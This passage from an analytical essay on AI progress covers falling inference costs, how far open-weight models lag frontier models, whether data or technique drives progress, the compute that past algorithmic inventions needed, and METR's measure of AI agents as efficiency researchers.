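Ord's and Denain's figures are compatible because Ord's concern the cost of new abilities and Denain's concern the later cost of the same abilities. If the next record needs 100 times more inference, a 5-fold to 10-fold yearly fall in cost would cancel the increase in two to three years. By then the frontier may need another 100-fold increase. They still disagree about how much reinforcement learning can improve a model without longer answers, and how long costs can keep falling. There is too little public data to settle either question. Denain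 expects that very small models will never handle some complex tasks, and says that test scores may overstate the abilities of distilled models.

Denain also names distillation as a major reason existing abilities get cheaper. So although his figures give reason to hope that high costs won't last, they don't show that costs would keep falling without new frontier models.

### How far open-weight models lag

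Open-weight models give some indication of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI put the best open-weight models an average of three months behind the most capable models from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months behind from January to May 2026. Both figures use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

For each day in 2026, the researchers took the best open-weight model so far and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model can count as caught up with a slightly lower estimated score. Requiring a higher score than the earlier leader raises the lag to six months. The true gap may be larger still, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers train more heavily for public ones. Companies also sometimes withhold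 their strongest models.

Other measures give a similar or longer lag. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched a score that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). Claude Fable 5 was already well ahead of both, with 60 points to their 51. On a visual test about assembling furniture, the lag was about seven months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

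If the dependence argument is right, the lag should be stable, because followers that need four months to copy each new model will always be about four months behind. But independent research can also produce a stable lag, as long as followers and leaders increase their compute at the same pace.

Suppose the leaders' training compute grows 4-fold a year and better methods add another 3-fold, for 12-fold growth in effective compute. A follower with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods would then stay 11 months behind. To stay only four months behind, it could have at most a 2.3-fold gap in effective compute, so it would need another advantage worth about 4.4-fold. For a six-month lag, it would need 2.9-fold. Copying could supply that much if Epoch AI's several-fold estimate is right, but so could unusually good research. The growth rates are assumptions, and real developers differ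 in more than compute.

Experts who study the lag disagree about its cause. *Keeping up with the GPTs* tentatively attributes the stable gap to a stable ratio of compute between leaders and followers. SemiAnalysis believes the gap moves in cycles, in which a frontier developer pulls ahead with an advance until others reverse-engineer it. An average over several years would hide these cycles. A long pause at the frontier would help test these explanations, because followers that only copy would stop once they caught up, while those with productive research of their own would move past the leaders.

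### Whether data is easier to copy than technique

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Dwarkesh Patel argues that the short lag also means better data must be the main cause of progress. He says competitors can collect data by buying a model's answers, but cannot learn its training settings or small design improvements that way. If those hidden techniques drove most progress, he reasons, followers would find it harder to catch up than they do.

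Copying saves so much partly because that data is expensive to produce. By his account, each skill needs example answers, explanations and marking schemes from at least hundreds of human experts, and the companies that supply them earn billions of dollars a year.

If Patel is right, this supports the conditional trend for new skills, because someone has to fund the original data. It matters less for old skills, since followers can reuse the data they already have.

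One weakness in this argument is that followers can learn techniques by other routes. DeepSeek published many of its methods, researchers move between companies, and outsiders can reconstruct an invention from limited information. *Keeping up with the GPTs* also questions whether copied answers are enough to teach a model to reason across many kinds of task, and predicts that followers will need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. The lag shows that followers catch up quickly, but not which of these routes matters most.

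### How much computing inventions have needed

A stall in spending could also slow the invention of better methods, which researchers have to test on expensive chips. Barnett (2025) estimated how much computing past innovations had needed in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. For each, he added up the operations used in the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and recorded the hardware's speed where the paper gave enough information.

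| Invention | Purpose | Operations in the experiments | Hardware speed (trillion operations a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Basic design of the model | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| FlashAttention | Less movement of data within a chip | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |
| ZeRO | Training spread over many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

The experiments for the Transformer paper took slightly fewer operations than nanochat's January 2026 run, which cost $73. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, mostly because they perform the same calculation more efficiently, so researchers can check the result without training a whole model. Testing them can still require many chips at once.

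Barnett asked whether governments could slow progress by limiting compute. He found that about half of the innovations needed no more compute than training GPT-2 did, and about half could have run on eight H100s. He concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Flat budgets at today's level would restrict compute much less, so they would leave ample room for experiments as large as those of the past.

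But experiments have been growing. Excluding innovations that needed negligible computation, the number of operations used per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year, with a 95% interval from 1.86 to 3.38. If this continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations, about 25 times as many as Meta used to train LLaMA 7B. A hypothetical developer that uses 10²⁶ operations a year on experiments could then run the experiments for 100 such innovations in 2028, but for only one in 2033.

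How much flat budgets would slow invention depends on why experiments have grown. Researchers may need larger tests because they have already made the easier discoveries, or they may simply use the chips they have. Barnett finds that experiments grew along with the available hardware, and he expects researchers with less compute to run smaller tests and abandon unpromising ones sooner. If he is right, invention would slow less than the calculation implies.

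His figures also leave out failed experiments, later tests at large scale and the unpublished inventions of companies such as OpenAI, so the true requirement is probably higher. He counts every innovation equally, so half of them could account for much more or much less than half of the savings.

### AI systems as efficiency researchers

AI systems may also lower costs by doing some of this research themselves. By April 2026, AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, were credited with four recent entries in the NanoGPT speedrun. Agents also found the changes that led to one of nanochat's records that March.

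To find out whether such agents are worth their cost, METR (2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon. It compares how much improvement people and agents achieve for the same money, including spending on tokens and experiments. The horizon is the budget below which agents achieve more than people.

In the speedrun, METR estimated that human labour cost very roughly $2,500 for each further 1% improvement. At that price, halving the training time would cost about $170,000 for about 69 improvements, which makes sense only if developers can use the methods in much larger training runs. After more than $10,000 of spending on agents, METR estimated the agents' expenditure horizon at $0 to $3,000. At best, then, the agents could compete with people only on the first, cheap improvements. This preliminary result covers one task and the agents METR tested by July 2026.

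Better agents could start a feedback loop by making AI more efficient, which would let developers run more or better agents. Ho's review explains when such a loop would speed up. Suppose doubling the total research effort so far multiplies efficiency by 2^*r*. If *r* is 0.5, efficiency rises 1.41-fold, so the same chips support 1.41 times as much research and each round adds proportionally less than the one before. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates.

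Published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Ho thinks many of them understate *r* by assuming too slow a rate of past progress, and overstate it by counting gains from increased training compute as research gains. He expects limited compute to restrain the loop, in which case savings found by AI agents would still depend on growing budgets. That restraint may be weaker for gains from better training data, such as new practice tasks for reinforcement learning, because they may not require larger training runs.
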